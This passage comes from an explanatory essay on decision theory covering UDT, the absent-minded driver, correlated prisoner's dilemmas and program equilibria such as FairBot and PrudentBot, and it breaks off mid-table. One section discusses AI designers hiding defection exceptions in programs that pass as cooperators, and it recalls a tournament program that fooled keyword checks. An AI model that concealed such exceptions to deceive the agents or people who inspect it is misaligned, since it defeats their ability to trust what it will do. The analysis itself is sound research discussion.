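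The best policy is always an equilibrium in such a game, because if one player could improve on it by switching, the whole team would gain, and it would not have been the best. But an equilibrium can be a local optimum, which no single change improves, without being the global optimum, which is at least as good as every other policy. An agent that considers one entry at a time, with accurate beliefs about the rest, can't get from red twice to green twice, because it would have to change both entries together.

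The labeled copies fail for a different reason, which is that each has a poor estimate of what the other will do. When both take A, they aren't in an equilibrium, because either could win the prize by switching. UDT 1.1 solves both problems by treating the team as a single player.

### The absent-minded driver

Economists found a related puzzle when studying a decision maker who forgets. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0, the second leads home and is worth 4, and driving past both leads to a motel worth 1. The exits look alike, and at either one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

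The driver's policy has only one entry, since he makes the same observation at both exits. Always exiting gets him 0, and always continuing gets him 1. He can do better by randomizing. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home when he continues once and then exits, and he reaches the motel when he continues twice. His expected payoff is

4 × p × (1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

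The puzzle begins when he reaches an exit, which he knew would happen. Under his plan, he always arrives at the first exit and arrives at the second two-thirds of the time. If he divides his belief in the same ratio, he gives a probability of 0.6 to being at the first exit and 0.4 to being at the second. He can now reconsider p for this exit and any that follow:

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

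The second bracket is his expected payoff if he is already at the second exit, where he gets 4 for leaving and 1 for going on. The total is highest at p = 1/3, at 1.8, compared with 1.6 for his original plan. He therefore wants to exit more often than he planned, although his preferences haven't changed and nothing unexpected has happened. If he had used p = 1/3 from the start, his expected payoff would have been 1.

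Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They argue that the driver can decide only what to do at the exit where he is, and must take his behavior at the other exit as given. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. There is then a 0.6 chance that he is at the first exit and a 0.4 chance that he is at the second. Exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues from the first exit, he reaches the second, where his plan is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he continues from the second, he ends up at the motel, which is worth 1. Continuing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

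Other researchers also defended the plan, for different reasons. According to Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Gilboa treats the driver as two independent agents. The only symmetric equilibrium of their game is the original plan. In another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues, for an average payoff of 2, but a driver who can't tell the exits apart can't use it. Halpern lets the driver reconsider only at the first exit he reaches, so he is certain which exit he is at, and his best p is again 2/3.

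Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded that the original model rules out a change of plan. They asked what "mysterious psychic process" would convince a driver that changing his action now is no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances later. Lipman had described a driver who assumes that the probability he chooses now will also apply at any later exit. If his beliefs must also match his final policy, he exits with probability 5/9. That policy has an ex ante value of about 1.19, below the 1.33 of the original plan.

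In *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz accepts that the driver evaluates his strategy differently once he is on the road, but thinks the danger that he will abandon it is "only apparent." Dai brought the problem to LessWrong in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009), a post based on the paper by Aumann, Hart and Perry.

The calculations differ in how much of the drive the driver thinks he controls. On Aumann, Hart and Perry's account he controls only one exit, and on Lipman's, this exit and any later one. A driver who follows UDT asks what his decision program should output wherever it runs, including at an exit he may already have passed. Under both versions of UDT, he therefore maximizes 4p − 3p² and continues with probability p = 2/3, without needing a probability that he is at the first exit. The driver who revises his plan is inconsistent because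 he considers exiting more often but takes for granted that, if he is at the second exit, he got past the first, which that policy would have made less likely.

The driver can keep to the best plan while deciding one exit at a time, and the same is true in other problems. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor, 2016) considers an agent that sees only its current observation and remembers nothing. SIA is the self-indication assumption, which here means that the agent's probability of being in a situation is proportional to how often it expects to be there. The driver's 0.6 and 0.4 follow this rule. Taylor proves that under the best policy ex ante, every action the agent might take is also best by CDT's standards, holding fixed what it does at other times. Otherwise the agent could raise its expected utility by shifting a little probability to a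 better action, and the policy would not have been best.

The converse fails here too. If the driver's payoffs are instead 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the motel, the best policy is always to continue, which earns 2. But a CDT driver who expects to exit every time knows that he is at the first exit. If he continued, he would expect to leave at the next one and get 0, so he exits and gets 1. A UDT 1.0 driver avoids this outcome because both exits give his program the same input.

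### Is the agent inside the predictor's simulation?

Taylor's result covers predictors that run copies of the agent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far it can be extended. They start from a causal argument for one-boxing that Neal also makes, which is that the agent might be the predictor's simulation. If a CDT agent gives this a probability of 0.5, it expects one-boxing to earn 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than two-boxing. Like the driver, this agent controls only one decision at a time, either the real choice or the prediction.

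How the agent divides its belief matters more when the predictor makes mistakes. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, simulates the agent after tails, and fills the box at random after heads, which makes it 75% accurate. Heads leads to one real choice, and tails leads to one real and one simulated choice. The rule Taylor uses, which Cooper and colleagues call generalized thirding, gives each of these three choices a probability of 1/3. A rival rule, halving, keeps the probability of each coin outcome at 1/2 and gives the simulated choice 1/4.

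Under both rules, the CDT agent takes one box when the prize is a million dollars, but not for every prize. Ex ante, one-boxing raises the chance of winning a prize V from 0.25 to 0.75 and costs $1,000, so it is better when V is above $2,000. Under thirding, the agent takes one box when V/3 > 2/3 × $1,000, which is also V above $2,000. Under halving, it takes one box when V/4 > 3/4 × $1,000, or V above $3,000. With a prize of $2,500, an agent that uses halving therefore takes both boxes and averages $1,625, while one-boxing would average $1,875.

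Many predictors don't run simulations, and another person may just reason in a similar way to the agent. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the probabilities of others' actions be any function of the agent's own probabilities, called a dependence function. They look for beliefs under which the best policy ex ante is *ratifiable*, meaning that a CDT agent who expects to follow it has no reason to deviate. Their results depend on the function.

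| Dependence function | Result |
|---|---|
| A polynomial with no negative coefficients | Simulations can reproduce the dependence exactly, and the best policy is ratifiable |
| Differentiable, so that it has a well-defined slope everywhere | Suitable beliefs exist, and the best policy is ratifiable |
| Continuous, so that it has no jumps | Increasingly accurate simulation models have ratifiable policies that approach the best ones |
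| Discontinuous | In some problems, no reasonable beliefs make the best policy ratifiable |

One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora wakes and chooses twice, without remembering the first time on the second, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 0 if only Dorothea does, and 2 if neither does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each awakening with probability F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Dorothea's ex ante expected payoff is 3 × F(p)² + 2 × (1 − p).

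Theodora would behave exactly this way if she simulated Dorothea three times on each awakening, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns probability 1/7 to being real. Cooperating is then better than defecting by 6/7 × 4 × F(p) × p × (1 − p) − 2/7, which is zero at two values of p.

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected payoff ex ante | Ratifiable? |
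|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

The best policy is ratifiable, as the theorem guarantees, but so are always defecting and the worst policy. Modified beliefs allow a CDT agent to stick to the best policy if it already expects to follow it, but they don't determine which of the three it should expect to follow. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the values in the middle column and chooses 0.88.

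In a second version of the example, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random a fifth of the time, and F(p) is the square root of 0.8p + 0.1. This isn't a polynomial, so no finite number of simulations reproduces it exactly. Cooper and colleagues instead use its slope to work out how much belief Dorothea should give to being Theodora. With one suitable choice of numbers, she gives it 5/6, and cooperating comes out ahead by 1/6. Always cooperating is also best ex ante, at 2.9. Other numbers would support the same policies, so it is hard to read the 5/6 as a fact about who Dorothea is likely to be. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies.

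This method can fail when the predictor's response jumps at a threshold. Suppose a predictor reads the agent's probabilities and fills box B only if the chance of taking one box is at least 90%. The best policy is to take one box with a probability of exactly 90%, because this guarantees the $1 million in box B and also collects the extra $1,000 one time in ten. A CDT agent randomizes only if both acts look equally good to it, so the effect it might have on box B must balance the $1,000 it might gain as the real agent. Beliefs that balance the two when the prize is $1 million cannot also do so when it is $2 million, although the best policy is the same. The agent would therefore have to change its beliefs about who it is when the prize changes, which Cooper and colleagues don't allow.

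Cooper and colleagues go further in their impossibility theorem, which gives a single problem where every acceptable set of beliefs fails. Acceptable beliefs must take seriously the possibility of being any exact copy that might exist and give no weight to situations that cannot arise. The positive results also require random choices at different times to be independent once everyone's probabilities are fixed, and Cooper and colleagues show that the results do not hold without this assumption either.

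## When two agents' choices are correlated

A UDT agent treats another agent's behavior as something it can influence only if that behavior depends on what the UDT agent's own program returns. With exact copies and perfect predictors, the dependence is complete. Most agents are only similar to each other, and some kinds of similarity give a UDT agent no reason to cooperate.

### What counts as a link

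The table lists four links between two choices, from strongest to weakest.

| Link | Example | Does it count in UDT? |
|---|---|---|
| Same program, same input | S receives X in two different rooms | Yes |
| Different programs that provably give the same outputs | Two makes of calculator do the same sum | Yes |
| Programs that agree on some inputs | Two players solve simple games alike but differ in other ways | Only on those inputs |
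| Statistical likeness | Two calculators both happen to be pink | No |

The computational and logical consequences that Dai defined in *Towards a New Decision Theory* cover every row except the last. Agreement on some inputs is probably the most common link between people, since two strangers may play a simple game the same way and still draw different pictures. This link helps the agent only if the two programs agree on the inputs they actually receive. Suppose one copy sees a light, which means the other has already chosen, and the other copy saw no light. The copies run the same program on different inputs, so their choices may differ.

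Yudkowsky and Soares describe two pink calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo. If the owner of the Paris calculator had bought a green one instead, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink. But the sums they display are linked, like those of Yudkowsky's calculators on Mars and Venus, because both compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two such systems "subjunctively depend" on that function. Ordinary causation is a special case of this dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator shows would have written something else if it had shown something else.

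Two calculators can agree without a common cause such as the history of arithmetic on Earth. A calculator built by aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently would give the same answers as ours. A common cause also isn't enough to link two outcomes in this way. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, but the cancer doesn't depend on any computation of what the smoker will decide. Similarly, two sisters may both have inherited their father's temper, but one of them can infer little from this about what would follow from her choice in a prisoner's dilemma, unless they also share a way of making that choice.

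The link between two agents' choices can also be imperfect. A cosmic ray might corrupt one calculator's circuits, or a predictor's model of the agent might contain mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such errors weaken the dependence without removing it. The agent then needs to know how much dependence is enough.

### Cooperating with a near copy

Suppose that the other player in a prisoner's dilemma makes the same choice as the agent with probability c, whichever choice the agent makes. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects), the agent can expect:

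- Cooperate: 3 × c + 0 × (1 − c) = 3c
- Defect: 1 × c + 5 × (1 − c) = 5 − 4c

Cooperating is better when 7c > 5, or c > 5/7, which is about 0.71.

For the general formula, let b be the best payoff, which goes to a lone defector, and w the worst, which goes to a lone cooperator. Let m be each player's payoff when both cooperate and d each player's payoff when both defect. Cooperating is worth c × m + (1 − c) × w, and defecting is worth c × d + (1 − c) × b. Rearranging shows that cooperating is better when

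c > (b − w) / [(b − w) + (m − d)]

In every prisoner's dilemma, b − w is larger than m − d, so the threshold is always above one half. It is close to one half when players lose almost everything by failing to cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares describe psychological twins who get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. In their example, the threshold is 1,001,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.5005. One-boxing starts to do better in Newcomb's problem at the same accuracy, which fits Lewis's claim that the two problems are the same.

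The formula assumes that c measures dependence, but a record of how often two players' choices matched may not measure it. Two people who always defect will match every time, although neither would have responded to a change in the other. Let x be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates, and y the probability that they cooperate if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 3x and defecting is worth 1 + 4y. If x and y are equal, defecting is better whatever their value. Even if the other player is certain to cooperate when the agent does, the agent should cooperate only if y is below one half.

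These probabilities depend on how the copy might differ. Suppose the other player runs S on the same input with probability k, and otherwise runs an unrelated program that cooperates with probability q. Then x = k + (1 − k) × q and y = (1 − k) × q, and cooperating is better when 3k − (1 − k) × q > 1.

| What the unrelated program does | The agent cooperates if k is above |
|---|---|
| Always defects | 1/3 |
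| Tosses a coin | 3/7 |
| Always cooperates | 1/2 |

To justify cooperating, the agent has to be more confident that it faces a copy if the alternative is a stranger who cooperates than if it is a stranger who defects. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 against a stranger who defects, but by 2 against one who cooperates, because it gets 3 when it could have had 5.

An outside observer can't always estimate k or c. Armstrong, who calls his anthropic decision theory a version of UDT for agents unsure which of several observers they are, discusses "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about how agents' decisions are related that are true if the agents hold them. Two similar players will both cooperate if they both think their choices depend on each other, and both defect if they both think otherwise. Their choices match in either case, and neither pair sees anything that would change its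 mind.

### A player who always cooperates

Suppose the other player cooperates no matter what, and the agent knows it. Then x and y are both 1, cooperating is worth 3, and defecting is worth 5. A UDT agent defects, as a CDT agent would. It cooperates with its copies because doing so has a higher payoff, and it has no general preference for treating cooperative players well.

Some people will dislike this result because the agent exploits the most trusting player it could meet. The standard reply is that the payoffs already include everything a player cares about. An agent that felt bad about exploiting a generous opponent would get a payoff of less than 5, and if it felt bad enough, it would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

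The agent may also have a selfish reason not to exploit players who always cooperate, if other players care how it treats them. Suppose a proportion r of its possible opponents always cooperate, and it can recognize them. The rest can predict the agent's policy, and cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with everybody. Cooperating with everybody earns 3. Exploiting those who always cooperate earns 5 from them but only 1 from the others, for an average of 1 + 4r, which is better only if r is above one half. If r is lower, a UDT 1.1 agent cooperates even when it knows that its opponent would cooperate anyway.

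A player can therefore be exploited without meaning to cooperate unconditionally. A player who cooperates with any opponent that looks trustworthy will cooperate with a convincing impostor whatever the impostor does. The impostor has a reason to cooperate only if the player can tell what it is going to do.

### Two designers and hidden code

Dai raised a harder case in a comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Omega asks two skilled people to each design an AI. The AIs take some one-player tests, such as Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, and then play a single prisoner's dilemma against each other without access to each other's source code. Each designer receives utility equal to their own AI's total score.

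Dai didn't think it irrational for people to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. He reasoned that if these two designers would defect, they should program their AIs to defect too, even if that meant adding an exception to a timeless or updateless program. He thought such exceptions were bad and asked what the right solution was.

Each designer has an incentive to add the exception. Suppose a proportion k of designers submit a plain program that cooperates, and the others submit the same program with the exception added. A plain program earns 3k on average, while a program with the exception earns 1 + 4k, which is higher for every k. So even if AIs that all run the same program would be right to cooperate with one another, each designer gains by submitting a slightly different program that nobody can distinguish from the rest.

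This assumes that one designer's decision doesn't depend on the other's. If the designers also think alike, deciding whether to add the exception is a prisoner's dilemma with a near copy, and they should leave it out if the probability that their decisions match is above 5/7. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species independently developing the same theory of rational choice, so even strangers' decisions might be correlated in this way. But knowing that the other designer accepts the same theory isn't enough to establish that correlation, because a designer could accept the theory and still add a hidden exception.

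Dai's tentative answer was the rule "do what my creator would want me to do," which needs no exceptions. When the agent receives an input X, it imagines that its creator had enough time and computing power to list the best output for every possible input, and it returns the output listed for X. The agent pays in counterfactual mugging because paying had the higher expected value for its creator when the creator wrote the program. In the final game, it defects if that is what its creator would want.

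One commenter suggested calling the rule "pass the buck" decision theory. Another argued that people's preferences are too large and too deeply buried for programmers to write down, although people use them all the time. Dai was unsure how the rule related to his own theory. The rule also leaves open whether the *creators* should cooperate, since they still have to judge how far their choices depend on each other. If the AIs could read each other's code, a designer could make an AI's cooperation depend on what it found in the other's code, and an exception would no longer go unnoticed.

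### One decider or nine

People can give too much weight to the correlation between several agents' choices when it is perfect. A commenter called Psy-Kosh devised an example in which 20 people draw marbles from a bucket, to show that a puzzle about copied minds didn't need copies. *Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* restates it with ten people who want to raise money for charity.

An organizer puts the ten in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, one of them, picked at random, becomes a decider. If it lands tails, nine of them do. Each person learns only whether they are a decider themselves. The deciders then say "yea" or "nay", and the organizer makes a donation:

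| | Heads, one decider | Tails, nine deciders |
|---|---|---|
| **All deciders say yea** | $100 | $1,000 |
| **All deciders say nay** | $700 | $700 |

If the deciders disagree, the charity gets nothing. Assume the ten people think so alike that all the deciders will give the same answer. If they discuss the problem beforehand, they will plan to say nay, because nay is worth $700 and yea is worth only ½ × $100 + ½ × $1,000 = $550.

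Now one of them learns that she is a decider. This is nine times as likely after tails as after heads, so she updates her probability of tails to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Saying yea now seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, so she says yea. Every other decider reasons the same way, and the group raises $150 less on average than if it had kept to the plan. The challenge in the post is to find the error, and answering only that UDT recommends nay does not count.

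The probability of 0.9 is correct, because nine of the ten people will guess the result correctly from their own role whichever way the coin lands. But as a commenter pointed out, if the coin lands heads, the one person who guesses wrong is the only one who gets to decide.

The decider misuses the probability by counting the same influence twice, once as a probability and once as an effect of her choice. There are nine deciders after tails, which gave her nine chances to be a decider, so from her point of view tails is nine times as likely as heads. She then also assumes that her answer determines all nine answers, and credits herself with the whole $1,000. But the nine deciders make one joint choice, and the coin is no more likely to give them that choice than to give a lone decider hers.

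She can correct this in several ways, shown here with the calculation that goes wrong in the second row.

| How the decider reasons | Yea | Nay |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't update, and all answers change together | $550 | $700 |
| Updates, and all answers change together | $910 | $700 |
| Updates, and takes an equal share of the credit | $110 | $140 |
| Updates, and expects the other deciders to say yea | $910 | $70 |
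| Updates, and expects the other deciders to say nay | $10 | $700 |

If she takes a ninth of the credit after tails, yea is worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110, and nay is worth $140. Each figure is one fifth of its ex ante value, so she makes the same choice as a UDT agent. The last two rows describe a CDT agent, who controls only her own answer. She does best by saying whatever she expects the others to say, so the group can get stuck on yea, as the agent in the button game could on red.

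The double counting can also occur without the rule that the deciders must agree. Suppose every decider who says yea separately adds $1 to the donation after tails and takes $20 from it after heads. Without updating, a policy of saying yea is worth ½ × 9 × $1 − ½ × $20 = −$5.50. A decider who updates and considers only her own contribution calculates 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $20 = −$1.10. Both results are negative, which counts against saying yea. If she updates *and* counts all nine contributions as hers, she calculates 0.9 × $9 − 0.1 × $20 = $6.10 and accepts a losing bet.

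Information about who the deciders are is sometimes worth using. In a variant suggested by a commenter, the deciders are given rocks, and an outside observer opens one door before making the decision. If she finds a rock, tails is 90% likely and she should say yea, for an expected $910. If she doesn't, she should say nay, for $700. This policy averages $805, which is better than always saying nay. The observer benefits from the information because she might have seen something else and acted differently. The deciders can't do this, because everyone who gets to speak has received the same message.

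If a person is not a decider, tails is only 10% likely, and a policy of saying yea gives an expected donation of 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $100 = $190. Compared with that policy, saying nay loses $210 on average when she is a decider and gains $510 on average when she isn't. *SUDT*, a LessWrong post about a simplified version of UDT, argues that this is a type of counterfactual mugging.

The resemblance becomes exact if we change the number of deciders from nine and one to ten and none. After tails, everybody is a decider and knows how the coin landed, so saying nay gives up a guaranteed $300. After heads, nobody is asked, but a predictor works out what they would have said and donates $700 if it is nay and $100 if it is yea. A group that considers only its present situation says yea after tails, while a UDT agent says nay for the same reason that it pays Omega.

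This connection also gives critics a way to resist the demand to identify an error. One commenter asked whether it makes sense to look for the error in refusing to pay in a counterfactual mugging. If the refusal follows correctly from a decision theory, the fault must lie in the theory. Another commenter thought that "yea" and "nay" could each be correct at the time for people who care far more about their own branch of reality than about others.

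*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* objects to using such cases against updating, arguing that some rules for updating on one's own situation are independently justified as rules of belief and that a bad fit with EDT is no reason to reject them. This defends the probability of 0.9 well, but it is less help to a decider choosing what to say, because a group that updates and treats its answers as fully dependent would pay up to $150 beforehand to be committed to answering "nay". UDT agents don't need to settle which rule of belief is correct before they choose, since they use only the prior.

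### When are two choices the same?

All these calculations assume that we can say when two players have made the same choice. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* shows that this assumption can cause problems. Superrational players assume that an opponent who reasons as they do will reach the same conclusion. Suppose that two exact copies each choose heads or tails, and each gets 1 if they match. They always win if they follow a fixed rule, such as picking the first option in alphabetical order. If each gets 1 only when they *differ*, a fixed rule always loses. Choosing at random wins half the time, but if the copies' surroundings are also identical, down to the random numbers they get, they can never win.

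Yet swapping the names of one player's options turns one game into the other. Game theorists normally assume that such a change makes no difference, so a theory on which copies win one game and lose the other violates a standard condition of rationality. The post accepts the reasoning in both games and concludes that theories of this kind won't produce a neat theory of games, and that nothing can fix this.

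Several commenters thought the problem was less serious. One pointed out that the players can break the symmetry if they can see their player numbers, as in the game with labeled copies. But the poster replied that twins who know their numbers needn't play alike in the prisoner's dilemma either.

The same commenter proposed replacing Nash equilibria with correlated equilibria, in which the players follow a shared signal and none of them gains by ignoring it. At a traffic light, for example, one driver sees green and goes while the other sees red and stops, although their situations are otherwise the same. In a repeated game, the history of play can serve as the signal. The poster was suspicious of this solution because the signals already have a meaning, which specifies what each player should do.

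A commenter who worked on distributed computing distinguished two problems, agreement and symmetry breaking, which computer scientists don't expect to be equally easy. If the copies can communicate and toss independent coins, each can toss n times and send the other the result as a binary number. The copy with the smaller number chooses heads and the other chooses tails. Their numbers match with probability 1 in 2ⁿ, or 1 in 1,024 for ten tosses. The poster answered that communication is useless to perfect copies, since each would receive the same message it had sent.

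The names of the options matter for a UDT agent because its decision is a string of symbols, and an exact copy of the agent returns the same string. If "left" means cooperate for one copy and defect for the other, two copies that both return "left" do opposite things. A further question is whether near copies tend to return the same string or to choose the same kind of act.

The problem is worse when the agents have different payoffs. Suppose one near copy has the usual payoffs, while the other would get 50 instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator. The formula gives a threshold of 5/7 for the first and 50/52, or about 0.96, for the second. If both believe that they match with probability c = 0.9, the first will cooperate and the second will defect, so the belief is false. They can't take c as given when deciding, because their decisions help determine c.

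An agent that chose a policy before learning which role it would have might want its copies to act differently. If it gave each role a probability of one half, mutual cooperation would be worth 3 on average, while having the first copy cooperate and the second defect would be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 50 = 25. A UDT 1.1 agent with that prior would choose the second policy and stick to it even after finding itself in the role that gets nothing. If its prior already included its role, it would not have this reason to accept getting nothing.

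## Conditional commitments between programs that can read each other

Agents with different designs can't rely on running the same program to link their choices, but they can link them by reading each other's code. If Dai's two designers let their AIs exchange source code before playing, each designer can write a program that cooperates only if the other program will. Each side can then check the other's conditional commitment.

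### Program equilibrium

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an act. Each program receives the other's source code, examines it however its author chose, and outputs an act in an ordinary game such as the prisoner's dilemma. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, because nobody can get more than 1 against a player who always defects. Letting programs read each other's code doesn't remove this equilibrium, but it adds others in which both players cooperate.

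People can't read each other's source code, so game theorists have paid the subject little attention. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, says he thinks it will matter more as people delegate decisions to software. His example is a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide how much to donate to other charities. He sees a partial precedent in governments, whose constitutions and declared policies commit them to certain responses.

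### Cooperating only with a copy

The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's code with its own, cooperating if the two are identical and defecting otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). McAfee and Howard each described it in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the term "program equilibrium", rediscovered it in 2004.

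If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects and the deviating player gets at most 1, so neither player can gain by switching programs.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can support any pair of average payoffs that the players could produce by choosing independently, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure if the other tried to minimize their payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. For example, one player's program might cooperate 60% of the time while the other's always cooperates, with each program defecting if the other isn't the one it expects. The first player averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 and the second averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The second player has no reason to switch programs, because any other program would get them at most 1.

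CliqueBot is fragile. An extra space in one player's code makes both programs defect. They also defect if one player words the same rule differently, such as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". The players therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand, which is hard if they write their programs at different times or don't know each other. A player could add a list of approved programs, but Barasz and colleagues object that the player would then be doing all the reasoning about whom to trust.

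Looser checks of the text can mistake a program that defects for one that cooperates. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winning program contained the words and defected anyway.

### Cooperating after finding a proof

A program can avoid depending on the other program's exact text by reasoning about what that program will do. The program that Barasz and colleagues call FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

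When two FairBots play each other, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other cooperates. This seems to require a proof about the other's proof, and so on without end. Their rules are consistent with both cooperating and with both defecting, but Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, implies that both cooperate.

The theorem applies to any formal system S that includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Let □P be the statement that P has a proof in S. Löb's theorem is then:

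If S proves □P → P, then S proves P.

The formula □P → P means that if S can prove P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this formula only when it can already prove P. If S proved the formula for every P, it would therefore prove every statement, including false ones. So a system whose theorems are all true cannot prove the formula for every P, even though the formula means only that the system's proofs are reliable.

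Now let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Vladimir Slepnev found the argument that both are true, which goes as follows:

1. By the programs' definitions, S proves □A → B and □B → A. If the second program can prove that the first cooperates, it cooperates, and vice versa.
2. It follows that if A and B both have proofs, both are true.
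3. Any proof of "A and B" supplies a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, S proves "A and B".
6. Each program's search finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

A player can't gain by deviating against FairBot either. If S proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program gets 5 against it. A program that defects gets 1, and one that cooperates gets at most 3, which is what FairBot gets against itself.

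The proof doesn't assume that the two programs have the same text, so FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and, within limits, use different formal systems. An unlimited proof search might never end, so a usable program has to stop at some maximum proof length. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for this case in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Programs with large enough limits still cooperate, even if their limits differ.

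A more serious difficulty is that someone must be able to prove things about the other program. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this may be impossible if the program is a large neural network.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. For the second proof, it also assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent. A FairBot defects when its proof search fails, and PrudentBot could never prove that the search fails without this assumption. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot.

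Barasz and colleagues answer the objection that defecting against CooperateBot is ungrateful with a facetious example. A cold virus could have mutated into something worse, and in a sense it "cooperated" by not doing so, but nobody thinks the patient should repay it by infecting friends. Oesterheld is less sure that defecting is wise when a strategic opponent wrote the program. Such an opponent might pick at random from a series of programs: CooperateBot, a second that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot, a third that checks how they treat the second, and so on. Anyone who exploits CooperateBot would then lose the cooperation of the second program.

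### Simulating the other program

A program could also just run the other program and copy what it does. Two such programs would never finish, since each would run the other, which would run the first again. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this with a small probability ε:

- With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the other program.
- Otherwise, run the other program on this program's code and do whatever it does.

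When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a chance ε of being the last. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 99 if ε is 0.01. The last program in the chain cooperates outright, and each program before it copies that move, back to the real player. Both players therefore cooperate every time, however small ε is. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat in a repeated game, with the simulation taking the place of the previous round.

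Suppose the other player instead submits a program that cooperates with probability p. The simulating program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε) × p. With the payoffs used so far, the deviating player's average is

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε) × p − (1 − ε) × p²

This equals 3 when p = 1, and 1 + 4ε when p = 0. At ε = 0.01, a player who always defects gets 1.04, so full cooperation is much better. The formula has its maximum at p = 1 as long as ε is no more than 1/3. Above that limit, a player can gain by defecting occasionally. At ε = 0.4, defecting one time in six yields about 3.02. The limit depends on the payoffs. It is 2/3 in the dilemma used by Oesterheld (2022) in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, where a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5.

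This program responds only to what the other program does, so the spacing and wording of that program's code don't matter. It can also run a neural network that nobody knows how to analyze. However, it does slightly worse against defectors, averaging 0.99 instead of 1 when ε is 0.01, and lowering ε to reduce this loss makes the simulations run longer. Like FairBot, it cooperates with CooperateBot.

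The method fails with three players. A program that has to simulate two others starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, or 1.98 at ε = 0.01, so the number of simulations tends to grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers, which determines how many levels deep the simulations go. Simulating programs can then reach any outcome in which every player gets more than their secure minimum. Without the shared random numbers, no program that relies on simulation can reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

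### Programs by different authors

Robustness matters most when the players have chosen different methods. Oesterheld's 2022 note finds that the proof-based and simulating programs all cooperate with one another. The table shows what each row's program does against each column's program when ε is small.

| | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Simulating program | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
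| **CliqueBot** | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| **FairBot** | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
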